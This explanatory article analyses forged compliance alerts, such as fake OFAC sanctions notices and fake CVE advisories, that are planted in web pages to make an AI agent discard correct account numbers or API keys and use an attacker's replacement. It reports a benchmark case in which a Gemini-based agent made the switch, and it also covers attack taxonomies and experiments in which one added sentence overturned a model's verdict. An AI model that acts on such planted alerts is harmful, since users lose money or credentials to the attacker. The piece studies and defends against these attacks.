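# Fabricated compliance alerts against language-model agents: how correct data can be made to look risky

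## Agents, injected content and official alerts

A fabricated compliance alert is a forged warning that something an AI agent is about to use carries legal or security risk. It is made to look as if it came from a regulator, a bank or a security body. An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as file access, email, web browsing and payments. If the agent accepts the alert, it may replace a correct account number or credential (a password or access key) with one an attacker has supplied.

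*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on personal AI agents, describes such a case. An agent doing treasury work was preparing a wire transfer, and the files on its machine held the correct details for the payee. It then opened a web page that looked like a monitoring dashboard. The page carried a notice that the payee's account was on hold under US sanctions, along with a "verified replacement". The researchers, playing the attacker, had invented both. The agent used the replacement, although the original number was correct and nothing on the page indicated otherwise. No money moved, because the test software intercepted every outgoing action.

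The researchers observed the substitution in an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that newer ones have since replaced. Their explanation, that the agent acted out of fear of regulatory consequences, is an inference from its behaviour.

### How outside text reaches the model

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. To do anything else, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. One example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers. Wei and colleagues report that it attracted millions of users within weeks of going viral in late January 2026. Its users choose a model and can give it access to their files, email accounts and cryptocurrency wallets.

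Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, break the loop into six steps:

1. The agent receives a system prompt, which the developer wrote, and a user prompt, which holds the user's request.
2. In some designs it fetches background documents from a database.
3. In some designs it also writes out its reasoning about what to do next.
4. The model generates a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and the parameters for it (for a payment, say, the amount and the account number).
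5. The software environment runs the tool.
6. The result goes back to the agent, and the loop returns to the second step.

At each turn the model works from its context, which is all the text the scaffold has given it. When the agent in the opening case began to fill in the transfer, its context held the developer's rules, the user's request, the contents of the payee file and the text of the web page in a single sequence.

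An ordinary program keeps its inputs separate, so input from one channel cannot be mistaken for input from another. Scaffolds put separators between the parts of a model's context, and models learn to give them weight, but the separators are also just text. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe the user's request and the attacker's text as "the same kind of tokens" (the word fragments that a model processes), and a token contains no record of who wrote it.

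Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for a name or an address. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models, according to the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) quotes the same post as saying that developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

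Developers can train a model to rank its sources by authority. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, summarises several vendors' documents as one such ranking. The platform's system prompt has full authority, the end user's message has a medium amount, and tool outputs, retrieved documents and web pages have none. By default, text from a lower-ranked source must not override an instruction from a higher-ranked one, however authoritative its wording.

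The model learns this ranking through training and can fail to apply it. The ranking is also a rule about who may give orders, and a page with no authority to give orders may still be good evidence. An agent that looks up an exchange rate or a supplier's new address has to rely on what it finds. Wang and colleagues use the term "context-dependent tasks" for work in which the agent is allowed to let its findings determine its actions, such as following a configuration file or carrying out an if-then instruction. A request to pay a supplier unless something is wrong with the account would be one. They argue that many defences and benchmarks overlook such tasks, which makes defences that simply block outside text look better than they are.

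### Commands, false values and reframed true values

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places adversarial content in material that an agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text into the conversation. Damianakis and Psounis write the context as C = (s, u, d), where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the collection of documents, tool results and web pages. If x is the attacker's text, direct injection inserts x into u and indirect injection inserts it into some part of d. The attacker looks for the x most likely to make the model produce a response that meets the attacker's goal.

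Wei and colleagues assume an attacker with modest powers, who cannot alter the system prompt, the model or the scaffold, or see the agent's internal state. The attacker does know roughly how the user's files are organised and what the task is, and can plant content in exactly one of three places: an instruction file in the agent's workspace, an email from a spoofed colleague, or a web page. The forged sanctions notice was delivered through a web page, the channel that agents typically trust least.

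Attacks of this general kind occur outside laboratories. Damianakis and Psounis list EchoLeak among the exploits that vendors have confirmed. In that attack, an email caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak data without the user clicking on anything. They also cite Google's measurement of a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026.

Hostile content can take several forms. In the wire transfer example, the page could contain a command to send the money to a certain account. This attack works only if the model treats a sentence on a web page as an order it should follow, which is the mistake that the ladder of authority is meant to prevent. Most definitions of prompt injection describe this form. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) refers to "instructions placed in external content", and Damianakis and Psounis treat every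 injection as giving an instruction.

In data substitution, the page displays a false value instead of giving an order. For instance, it might show the payee's account number with a few digits changed. The attacker hopes the agent will use this value over the true one in its own file, but an agent that compares the two can see that they differ.

Context reframing leaves the true value in place but changes what the agent thinks it may safely do with it. The page gives the same account number for the payee as the file but adds that the account is under sanctions review, so comparing the two numbers reveals no conflict. The notice in the opening case also introduced a false replacement value, but presented it as a way around a legal problem rather than as a correction to the file.

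Whether a reframing attack counts as prompt injection depends on the definition. Damianakis and Psounis define a social engineering class as text that offers a claim about the speaker or the real world as a reason to comply, including claims of authority, threats and false premises. A forged alert fits this class if it also asks for something. An alert that only reports a hold and lists an alternative account makes no explicit request, so it fits less well in a scheme built around injected instructions. A broader definition, which counts any adversarial content as prompt injection, covers both kinds of alert.

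*LoginTrap* (2026), a study of phishing-style attacks on web-browsing agents, similarly distinguishes instructions embedded in a page's text or markup from manipulation through deceptive design and social-engineering contexts. In OpenAI's experience, the most effective real attacks are coming to look more like social engineering and less like simple attempts to override the prompt.

The usual measure of how well such attacks work is the attack success rate:

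attack success rate = (test cases in which the agent fully completes the harmful action) / (all test cases)

An agent that wavers, or that mentions the attacker's account number only to reject it, has not completed the action. Wei and colleagues ran each model on each case three times and recorded the majority outcome, which slightly undercounts attacks that succeed only occasionally. If runs are independent and an attack succeeds on each with probability p, it succeeds in at least two of three with probability 3p² − 2p³. An attack that works one time in five would therefore be recorded as a success only about 10% of the time, although an attacker who can try repeatedly needs just one success.

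The attack success rate also depends on which attacks are in the set. While building theirs, Wei and colleagues tested attacks against leading models, reworked them and dropped designs that failed. A 50% success rate on such a set would not mean that half of the hostile pages an agent meets in ordinary use would succeed.

### The alerts that attackers imitate

The sanctions notice relies on the authority of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers and enforces economic sanctions. OFAC's main list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List), contains the names of thousands of people and organisations. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), US persons generally may not do business with anyone on the list and must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed party.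 The public can search the list for free.

A sanctions notice is hard to dismiss out of hand for two reasons. First, OFAC's sanctions list changes often. Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026) counts 82 people and entities that OFAC added in February 2026 alone, so a model's training data cannot settle who is on the list today. Second, the list is incomplete by design. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company is generally off limits if blocked persons together own half of it or more, even if it is not on the list, so a payee can pass a name search even though the user is not allowed to pay it.

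Most businesses would expect their bank to tell them about a compliance problem. Banks must know who their customers are, and they look more closely at those they consider risky, a process called enhanced due diligence. A notice that a payment is awaiting such a review is ordinary in a finance department. One of the forged pages that Wei and colleagues describe imitates one of these notices from a large bank and cites an OFAC review as the reason, so it appears to have the authority of both institutions.

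By convention, security advisories identify flaws using Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of known flaws in software and hardware. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, each flaw has one record, so that people discussing it can be sure they mean the same flaw. EchoLeak, for example, is CVE-2025-32711. Partner organisations publish the records, and the CVE Program's 25-year report lists the number of partners as more than 400, across 40 countries.

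An advisory commonly also gives a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In the current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and 9.0 or above is "critical". The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) cautions in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS measures severity, not risk. A flaw with a score of 9.8 is no danger to a company that does not run the affected software. NVD staff also assume the worst when a vendor withholds details, and give a flaw with no published details a 10.0. A genuine advisory can therefore have the highest possible score and very little explanation, as a forged one might.

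An agent cannot deal with forged alerts by ignoring all alerts, because ignoring a genuine one can be expensive. OFAC can impose civil penalties under strict liability, so a company may have to pay even if it had no reason to know it was breaking the rules. Under the statute behind most sanctions programmes, the maximum was $377,700 per violation as of January 2025. Ignoring an actual warning is worse. Arnold & Porter's *OFAC Imposes $7.1 Million Penalty on Gracetown, Inc. for Sanctions Violations* (2025) describes how a New York property company accepted 24 payments between April 2018 and May 2020 on behalf of an entity ultimately owned by the sanctioned oligarch Oleg Deripaska. OFAC had expressly notified the company about dealings with him in April 2018. Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* puts OFAC's total for the year at 14 actions worth more than $265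 million.

Delay in responding to a security alert can lead to a break-in, and the time allowed for a response is shrinking. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer the less dangerous ones. One reason CISA (2026) gave was that attackers with AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks. Smith (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* that the worst flaws must be fixed within three days, and that agencies have 180 days from the order, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new deadlines. An agent that helps run an organisation's computers would be failing at its job if it set aside a critical advisory because the text came from a web page.

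An alert's appearance is weak evidence of whether it is genuine. CVE numbers, severity bands and the vocabulary of sanctions law are public, so a forger can look them up as easily as a compliance officer.

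## How an alert changes the decision while the data stay correct

An agent that has to pay a supplier goes through a short piece of reasoning, whether or not it writes the steps out:

1. The records give X as the supplier's account number.
2. So X is the supplier's account.
3. So the payment should go to X.

Line 2 follows from line 1 if we assume that the records are accurate and up to date. Getting from there to line 3 also requires assuming that nothing forbids a payment to this account, which an agent has little reason to examine when handling ordinary payments.

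Data substitution targets line 2, which an agent can check against its other files. In tests by Wei and colleagues, every agent made this check and kept the local number.

Context reframing targets line 3. A forged sanctions notice leaves the agent's records unchanged and even depends on them, since a freeze on account X matters only if the agent was about to pay X. A forged security advisory has the same effect on a credential. The key in the agent's configuration file is correct and still opens the service, but the advisory makes it look unsafe to use.

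### What a comparison with the files can show

Suppose the agent checks account number X against the supplier's file, last quarter's transfers and the signed contract, and finds the same number in all three. That is good evidence that X belongs to the supplier. It doesn't show whether OFAC has frozen the account, because a freeze does not change an account's number. The records would match whether the freeze notice was genuine or forged.

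A little probability makes the point sharper. Write A for "X is the supplier's account" and B for "nothing bars a payment to X". Paying X is all right only if both hold:

P(all right to pay X) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Before the notice, each factor might be 0.99, so their product is about 0.98. If the agent partly believes the notice and lowers P(B given A) to 0.4, the product falls to about 0.4. Further matching records can push P(A) from 0.99 towards 1, but the product cannot exceed 0.4, so reading more files brings the agent no closer to resuming the payment.

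None of the files mentions a freeze, which hints that there isn't one. People often reason from missing entries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of concluding that there is no flight at noon because an airline's database doesn't list one. Such a conclusion is reasonable until something overturns it, and it is least reliable about recent events. A supplier file from last month would not mention a freeze that OFAC imposed this morning.

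The replacement value, Y, fails the comparison because it appears in none of the files. With a forged alert, the agent already has an explanation for this, since a real replacement issued today would also be missing from older files.

### Warrants and defeaters

The reasoning about the supplier is defeasible, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as "rationally compelling but not deductively valid". Adding a premise to such reasoning can remove the support for its conclusion even when all the old premises remain true, which never happens in a deductive proof.

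In 1969, the artificial intelligence researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found that a planning program needs to presume that an action will succeed once a short list of conditions holds. They called this the qualification problem. An agent that pays suppliers has to make the same presumption, or it would never finish checking for possible obstacles.

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the word "warrant" for the hidden assumption that makes it reasonable to go from an argument's data to its claim. *The Toulmin pattern*, from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, gives "rules, principles, inference-licences" as examples. For the payment, the datum is that X is the supplier's account, and the claim is that the money should go there. The warrant is roughly that one may pay a debt into the creditor's own account.

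Toulmin's scheme also includes a rebuttal, which ICAR's *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)* describes as the conditions that would defeat the inference. He was building on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who had noticed that an agreement can meet the standard definition of a contract and still fail because of an exceptional circumstance. A sanctions freeze is such an exception, and a forged notice is, in Toulmin's terms, a false report that the exception applies.

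John Pollock, an American philosopher, later divided defeaters into two types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion in this case. Suppose a wall looks red. A friend who inspected it in daylight and reports that it is white supplies a rebutting defeater. The discovery that a red lamp is shining on the wall supplies an undercutting one: the wall might still be red, but its looking red no longer shows that it is. (Toulmin's "rebuttal" is a condition under which a warrant fails, so despite the name it is often closer to Pollock's undercutting than to his rebutting.)

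### Undercutter or new reason

A forged alert has no bearing on the conclusion that X is the supplier's account. It arguably counts as either a rebutting or an undercutting defeater, in Pollock's terms, of the conclusion that the agent should pay X.

The case for undercutting rests on how legal prohibitions work. Jonathan Dancy distinguishes a reason that others outweigh from a reason that some further fact disables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects disabling both with undercutting and with what Joseph Raz called exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. A sanctions freeze seems to be an exclusionary reason. Once a treasurer learns of a freeze, an overdue invoice stops counting as a reason to pay into that account, so the treasurer is not supposed to weigh the freeze against how overdue the invoice is.

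By Pollock's definition, an alert reporting a freeze on X is a rebutting defeater of "pay X", because it counts against paying even when there is no reason to pay. Someone who owes the supplier nothing still has a reason not to send money to X, since the transfer would be illegal. By contrast, someone who had no reason to think the wall was red gets no reason from the red lamp to think it is some other colour. A message that the user had withdrawn the payment request would be a pure undercutter, because it would remove the reason to pay without counting against the account.

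The alert is therefore better read as presenting a new reason against acting, one that would rule out the usual weighing of reasons if it were genuine. Like undercutting, it leaves the evidence about the account unchanged.

This reading also requires fewer assumptions about the agent. Scott Sturgeon has argued that an undercutter works only together with a belief about what one's other beliefs are based on. Casullo (2018) rejects that claim in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*. Explaining the alert does not require settling this dispute, because a reason not to pay X could influence an agent that has no view about what its beliefs are based on.

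The alert does not justify paying Y on either reading. An agent that accepts the alert in full has a reason to stop and tell the user. Paying Y would be justified only if Y belongs to the supplier and nothing bars a payment to it, and the page is the only evidence for either claim. The attack therefore still depends on a false value, of the kind that agents refused when a page presented it as a correction.

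### One added sentence, unchanged evidence

In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's conclusion changes when an attacker adds one true sentence to the evidence and alters nothing else. They call this a one-relation attack because each sentence targets one link between evidence and conclusion. They take the idea of a warrant from Toulmin and that of an undercutter from Pollock.

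The victim model either read the abstract of a medical study and answered a research question with yes, no or maybe, or read a piece of C or C++ code and classified it as vulnerable or safe. Each task had 1,000 inputs, and half of the code samples were vulnerable. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna, acted as the attacker and had access to the correct answers. It chose a warrant that the answer seemed to depend on and wrote up to ten sentences, each meant to qualify that warrant without stating a verdict or going beyond the source. The victim model received one of these sentences at a time, together with all the original evidence.

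In one case, the code copied the contents of a log into a web page without making them safe to display, so anyone who could write to the log could plant a script in the page. GPT-5.6-luna, the victim in this case, correctly called the code vulnerable, with a stated confidence of 0.93. The attacker then added a note that one memory write stayed within its buffer. The note was true but unrelated to the flaw. GPT-5.6-luna changed its verdict to safe, with a stated confidence of 0.98.

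Across eighteen models, at least one of the ten sentences overturned an initially correct answer in an average of 54.9% of cases for proprietary models and 80.0% for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The medical results are more reliable than the code results, and averaged 57.8% for proprietary models and 66.8% for open-weight ones. On the code task, the open-weight models lost 93.1% of their correct answers, but they had initially been right only 54.4% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. Many of the lost answers were probably little better than guesses.

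Allowing ten tries with feedback also makes the attack easier. When the attacker had to choose one sentence without seeing how the victim responded, it overturned 36.6% of GPT-5.6-luna's correct medical answers and 32.0% of its correct code answers. For GPT-5.6-terra, the most accurate model on the medical task, the figures were 26.8% and 20.5%.

An attack on the code task can hide a real flaw or create a false alarm. The false alarms are more like compliance alerts, which make something harmless look dangerous. With ten tries, the attacker got GPT-5.6-luna to label as unsafe 47.2% of the safe functions it had correctly judged safe. The model's stated confidence gave little warning of these errors, since 91.2% of all the code answers it changed from correct to incorrect came with a confidence of at least 0.8.

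Hu and colleagues compared five models trained to reason at length with ordinary models of the same size. On the medical task, the decisions of all five reasoning models were easier to overturn. On the code task, the results were mixed.

To find out what made the sentences work, the researchers ran two controls on 100 cases from each task, with GPT-5.6-luna as both attacker and victim and three sentences per case. In one control, each sentence qualified an inference that did not bear on the answer. In the other, each sentence repeated a detail from the evidence behind the key inference without casting doubt on anything.

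| What the added sentence did | Medical answers overturned | Code answers overturned | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified the key inference | 55% | 37% | 46% |
| Qualified an inference that did not bear on the answer | 27% | 21% | 24% |
| Restated a detail behind the key inference | 11% | 28% | 19.5% |

Both gaps are large in medicine, but in code the nine-point gap between qualifying the inference and merely restating a detail could easily be chance (p = 0.136). Much of the effect in code may come from pointing the model at certain lines. A neutral restatement also overturned 28% of correct code answers within three tries, which suggests that those answers were unstable.

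### When weakening one link is enough

Hu and colleagues offer a simple model of when one sentence can reverse a verdict. Each possible answer has a score, which is the sum of the support it gets from all the warrants, and the correct answer leads its nearest rival by some margin. A sentence can weaken one warrant, though only as far as the source allows. The verdict flips if

(largest possible weakening) × (how much more the warrant supports the correct answer than the rival) > margin

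Suppose the correct answer has 10 points and its rival has 7, a margin of 3. One warrant gives 5 points to the correct answer and 1 to the rival, a difference of 4. If a sentence weakens that warrant by 80%, the correct answer drops to 6 and the rival to 6.2, so the rival wins. If the source allows a weakening of only 50%, the scores are 7.5 and 6.5, and the correct answer still wins. If the warrant favoured the correct answer by only 2 points, even removing it completely would not change the result.

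The researchers did not measure any such scores inside a language model, so the threshold is a way of thinking about the results and not a finding. It helps explain the payment case. Ten matching records and a signed contract seem to strongly support paying X, but they all depend on a single warrant, the permission to pay an account that belongs to the supplier. If the agent gives up that permission, the records and the contract no longer support the payment.

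### Second opinions on the same text

The claim that the added sentences were true rests on a check by GPT-5.6-luna, the model that wrote them. It judged that the source supported 386 of the 438 sentences that had overturned its own medical answers, and 390 of the 407 that had overturned its code answers. The check was lenient, since the instructions allowed reasonable interpretations as well as explicit facts, but about one in eight of these medical sentences still failed.

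In a separate test, the model looked for a sentence that did not belong in the altered inputs, without being warned of an attack. It found the added sentence in 33 of the medical cases and 36 of the code cases. It also flagged the unaltered versions of 112 of the 438 medical abstracts as suspicious.

Discussion among models did not help either. Hu and colleagues formed teams of three models: GPT-5.6-luna, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Microsoft's Phi-4. They used cases that all three had answered correctly on the original evidence and in which the added sentence had changed GPT-5.6-luna's answer. Each model first answered alone from the altered evidence, then answered again after reading the others' answers and reasons. A majority vote decided the team's answer in both rounds.

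The researchers chose 232 cases in which the first vote was right and 232 in which it was wrong, so the error rate before discussion was 50.0% by design. After discussion, 55 of the teams that had been right were wrong, and 11 of the teams that had been wrong were right. The error rate rose to 59.5% (276 of 464). If those rates held in general, a round of discussion would reduce errors only if more than five in six teams started out wrong.

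The experiment had no condition in which the models reconsidered without seeing each other's answers, so it cannot show that the discussion itself caused the harm. The researchers suggest that agreement among the three models added no evidence because all of them had read the same misleading sentence. If so, a second agent that reviews a payment after reading the same forged notice as the first would also add no evidence by agreeing.

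### Where the comparison with alerts stops

The one-relation attack is good evidence that added text can change a model's conclusion even when all the original evidence stays in place. It is weaker evidence about compliance alerts, mainly because the sentences it adds are meant to be true. They don't change the correct answer, so a model that changes its verdict has made a reasoning error. A forged sanctions notice is false, but a genuine one would change the right action, so an agent that stops the payment has reasoned well from a false premise. The experiment did not test how readily models believe forged notices.

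The tasks were also judgements about a fixed text. The victim models had no tools, so they could not look anything up or move money. In the medical task they were told to decide only on the evidence provided, and the attacker's sentence was a numbered line of that evidence. In the code task it was an analyst's note. Both positions are more trusted than that of a web page in an agent's context. The eighteen models included none of the five that Wei and colleagues tested, and no Gemini or Claude models.

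### Does context manipulation beat direct commands?

Wei and colleagues write that their result parallels earlier findings that manipulating context works better than injecting instructions directly. They cite Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, as support, but that paper contains no such finding.

Kang and colleagues describe a defence called IntentGuard. It prompts a model to list the instructions it intends to follow, traces each one to the part of the input it came from, and flags or masks any that came from an untrusted source. They tested it against four kinds of attack: fixed templates, two automated searches for effective wording, and a method in which another model keeps rewriting the injected text. All four inject instructions, so the results can't be used to compare their success rates with those of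 attacks that work through context alone.

If anything, the paper's central idea points away from the claim. Kang and colleagues hold that an attack's success depends on whether the model intends to follow instructions from untrusted data. They come closest to discussing context manipulation when they remark that some of other people's defences do little against an attacker who only wants to slip misinformation or a phishing link into an email summary. That gap is weak evidence about which kind of attack succeeds more often.

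Hu and colleagues did not test direct commands either, so the claim rests on what Wei and colleagues saw while developing their attacks.

### The "fear" explanation

Wei and colleagues infer fear, which they call a psychological mechanism and contrast with an informational one, trust in the source. The contrast is hard to maintain, because an agent must believe an account is under sanctions before it can avoid the account for that reason. In the treasury case, the forged page was the only evidence of sanctions, so trust in the page has to be at least part of the explanation.

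The evidence offered for fear is that alerts about account freezes worked and milder warnings failed. An agent that feared penalties would behave this way, but so would one that had learned not to pay frozen accounts, because a mild warning would not trigger that rule. An agent that imitated how finance staff respond to such notices, or that weighed the consequences of being wrong, would also behave this way.

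The benchmark's two controlled experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. The researchers varied the length of the conversation in one and replaced colleagues' names with job titles in the other. Neither experiment changed what would happen to anyone who ignored an alert, and neither included Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that made the switch in the treasury case.

Some web pages that failed while the researchers were developing their attacks come closer to a test. They gave a different account number with a harmless reason for the change, such as an account migration, and no agent accepted it. This is some evidence that fear made the difference. But those pages also contradicted the local files about which account was current, which the sanctions notice did not do, and the researchers did not change one feature at a time between versions.

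A cleaner test would vary only the page's reason for not using X. One version would report that OFAC had frozen the account, and the other that the bank had closed it the week before. Both are good reasons not to pay X, but only ignoring the freeze carries a legal penalty. If agents switched to the replacement equally often in both versions, the threat of a penalty would not be needed to explain the switch. Wei and colleagues report no such experiment.

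## Why severe alerts work and what the offered replacement does

Wei and colleagues report that only severe alerts changed the agent's behaviour. In their finance scenario, the agent acted on notices of sanctions flags and account freezes but ignored moderate risk scores and suggestions for a better payment route. In their software scenario, a page imitating a GitHub security advisory linked the agent's key for Stripe, a payment service, to a credential-theft campaign. The agent gave up the key when the advisory cited a critical flaw (severity 9.8 out of 10) that attackers were already exploiting. It ignored low-severity advisories like those GitHub's Dependabot tool routinely sends developers.

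The researchers call this calibration "precise", but they give no success rates by severity. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave way, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, resisted at every severity. The alerts also differed in type as well as severity. An account freeze prohibits a payment, whereas a moderate risk score does not and a routing suggestion is hardly a warning, so an agent could ignore the last two without weighing their severity.

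The problem is what the agent does after it decides an alert is serious, not that it responds to severity.

### A threshold that falls as the penalty rises

A worked example shows how severity could matter even to an agent that finds all alerts equally believable. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has shown that any model does this arithmetic.

An agent is about to pay a supplier $100,000 into account X, the correct one. It reads an alert that describes X as frozen and offers account Y instead. Suppose the agent considers only two actions, paying X as planned or switching to Y. Let

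- q be the probability that the alert is genuine,
- A be the payment lost if the alert is a forgery and the agent switches, and
- S be the penalty if the alert is genuine and the agent pays X.

The expected costs are then

pay X: q × S

switch to Y: (1 − q) × A

Switching costs less when qS is greater than (1 − q)A, which rearranges to

q > A / (A + S)

With A at $100,000 and S at $400,000, the threshold is 20%. If S is $10,000, the threshold is about 91%. An agent that thought each alert had a 50% chance of being genuine would therefore switch accounts when the penalty was $400,000 and pay as planned when it was $10,000.

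The larger figure is close to the statutory maximum for a single violation, but OFAC can also send a cautionary letter or take no action, and it may treat a company's compliance programme as a mitigating factor. A forger has no reason to mention these possibilities, which lower the expected penalty. If the expected penalty were $40,000, the threshold would rise to 71%.

In fact the forger can choose S. Someone who invents a freeze can also invent the fine, and a bigger fine costs nothing to write. An agent that was 95% sure the alert was fake would still switch, on this reasoning, if it believed the penalty exceeded $1.9 million. (The estimate of q ought to depend on other things too, including how many alerts appear at once.)

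### Holding the payment

The agent can also hold the payment and ask someone. Say that the delay costs $500 whether the alert is genuine or not, and gives the user time to find out. At q = 50%, the expected costs are:

| Action | If the penalty is $400,000 | If the penalty is $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay X as planned | $200,000 | $5,000 |
| Switch to Y | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Hold and check | $500 | $500 |

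Holding is by far the cheapest option in both columns, and it remains the cheapest over a wide range of beliefs. Paying X is cheaper than holding only if q is below 0.125% under the larger penalty, or below 5% under the smaller one. Switching is cheaper than holding only if q is above 99.5% under either penalty.

The last figure doesn't change with the penalty for paying X, because holding and switching to Y both avoid it. A bigger penalty is a stronger reason not to pay X, but it isn't a reason to prefer Y to holding. Only near-certainty that the alert is genuine could justify that preference. The two-action version mistakenly left out holding, so it treated every argument against X as a reason to switch to Y.

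Even this is too kind to the alert, because it assumes that paying Y would be legal if the alert were genuine. Sanctions usually apply to people and companies, whatever account number they use. If OFAC has blocked the supplier, sending the money to another of the supplier's accounts is a violation as well. The expected cost of switching becomes

q × S + (1 − q) × A

which exceeds the cost of paying X for any q below 1. At q = 50% and a $400,000 penalty, switching costs $250,000 and paying X costs $200,000. An agent that switches accounts to escape sanctions on the supplier would do better to ignore the alert altogether.

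A new account number might help in one situation, when OFAC has blocked the supplier's bank but not the supplier. The supplier could then reasonably ask to be paid at a different bank. But that request would come from the supplier, since neither OFAC nor the payer's bank decides where a supplier wants to be paid.

### Two parts of one alert

The forged notices that worked contained both a warning about the correct value and a replacement for it. In the Stripe case, Wei and colleagues used an "emergency interim token" as the replacement.

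To steal a payment, the attacker needs the agent to reject the correct payment details (X) and accept the attacker's replacement (Y). A warning alone can stop the payment but cannot redirect it. The money stays with the user if the agent believes the warning and goes to the supplier if it doesn't, so the attacker gets nothing. Offering a replacement without a warning is ordinary data substitution, and twelve successive web-page designs that tried this failed on every model.

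An agent can therefore take the warning seriously and still discard the number that came with it. If the alert turns out to be genuine, the agent loses little, because the warning is the useful part.

An agent may accept the replacement number because doing so lets it heed the warning and still complete the task. Each conversation in the test ended with sixteen turns in which the user asked for finished documents, such as email drafts and checklists. An agent that held the payment would have had to leave out the account number or explain why it could not finish. This is a conjecture. Wei and colleagues do not report trying the same alert without the replacement, which would show whether the agent then stopped, asked the user or went ahead with X.

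### What happens to money under real sanctions

Under OFAC's procedure, an organisation whose screening software raises an alert should evaluate it before blocking the property, rejecting the transaction or proceeding. For a name match, OFAC recommends finding out which list the name came from and comparing the whole entry, including details such as addresses and registration numbers, with what the organisation knows about the other party. Many potential matches are false positives. An organisation that can reasonably rule a match out may go ahead with the payment.

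A bank must block funds when a sanctioned party has an interest in them. It does this by placing the money in a segregated, interest-bearing account on a US institution's books, as OFAC's *How does a financial institution block an account or a funds transfer?* (2002, updated October 2026) describes. The account may be debited only with OFAC's authorisation. If the law prohibits a transaction but no blocked party has an interest in it, the bank simply does not process the payment.

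So a real freeze can involve moving money to a different account, and a forger could make a replacement value look like part of that process. But in a real freeze, the money stays in that account, and the blocked person still owns it but cannot withdraw it. An account offered as another way to pay the supplier would give the supplier the access to money that blocking is meant to prevent.

FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, a manual that US bank examiners use, is even stricter about changes. Once a US bank has received a payment order that it must block, nobody may cancel or amend the order without OFAC's authorisation. Swapping the payee's account number would be an amendment. The treasury agent was still preparing its transfer, so the rule did not yet apply, but it shows how far the "verified replacement" was from normal compliance procedure.

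Banks and other organisations must report a blocked or rejected payment within ten business days of the block or rejection, so spending an hour or a day checking an alert beforehand creates no reporting problem. OFAC (2024) made its electronic reporting system the general route for filing these reports, which must include supporting documents such as payment instructions and invoices. OFAC also requires anyone still holding blocked property on 30 June to file an annual report by 30 September.

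Checking may take longer than it used to. In *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015), OFAC called human intervention "critical" and advised organisations without an exact match to talk to it before blocking anything. Since September 2026, however, OFAC has stated that it does not confirm potential matches or false positives. A company that calls the hotline may get guidance, but its own compliance staff must decide whether the match is real.

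Ignoring an alert without checking it is risky. OFAC holds a bank responsible for a wire transfer if the bank had information that gave it reason to know a party was subject to blocking and it failed to act. An agent that reads a sanctions notice, pays anyway and tells nobody could leave its user in a poor position if the notice is genuine.

### How to replace an exposed key

A service such as Stripe recognises a key because it issued that key and keeps a record of it, so only the service can create a working replacement. Normally, the account's owner signs in to the service directly, creates a new key, puts it into the software that needs it and revokes the old one. If thieves are already using the old key, the owner may have to revoke it first, even though the software will then stop working for a while.

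A token printed on somebody else's web page does not fit this procedure. It won't work unless the issuer created it, and if so, it belongs to an account that the attacker may control. Software that uses such a token to collect customers' payments could be collecting them for the attacker.

The swap would also fail to remove the danger described in the warning. An exposed key is dangerous because other people can use it, and switching the agent to the "interim" key leaves the old one valid. The sanctions case is different because the user's own payment is the violation, so not paying prevents it.

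Holding is therefore a less complete answer for keys than for payments. If the warning is genuine, delay gives the thieves more time to use the key. But the owner can safely replace the key through the issuer without first settling whether the warning is genuine. If the advisory was forged, the owner has wasted some work and perhaps caused a short outage, but the attacker has gained no access, provided the owner reached the issuer through a known address rather than a link in the advisory.

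### "Safe account" fraud against people

Criminals have long used the same pairing of warning and replacement against people. A caller claims to be from the victim's bank or the police, says the victim's account is under attack, and offers a "safe account" for the money. The victim's records correctly show that the money is in the victim's own account, but the caller lies about whether it is safe there.

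Military Consumer, a US government website, describes a two-stage version of the scam. The scammer first calls or sends a message about a routine problem, such as a suspicious purchase or a virus. The scammer then transfers the victim to a supposed government official, who says the victim must move money to protect it. A forged web page delivers both stages at once.

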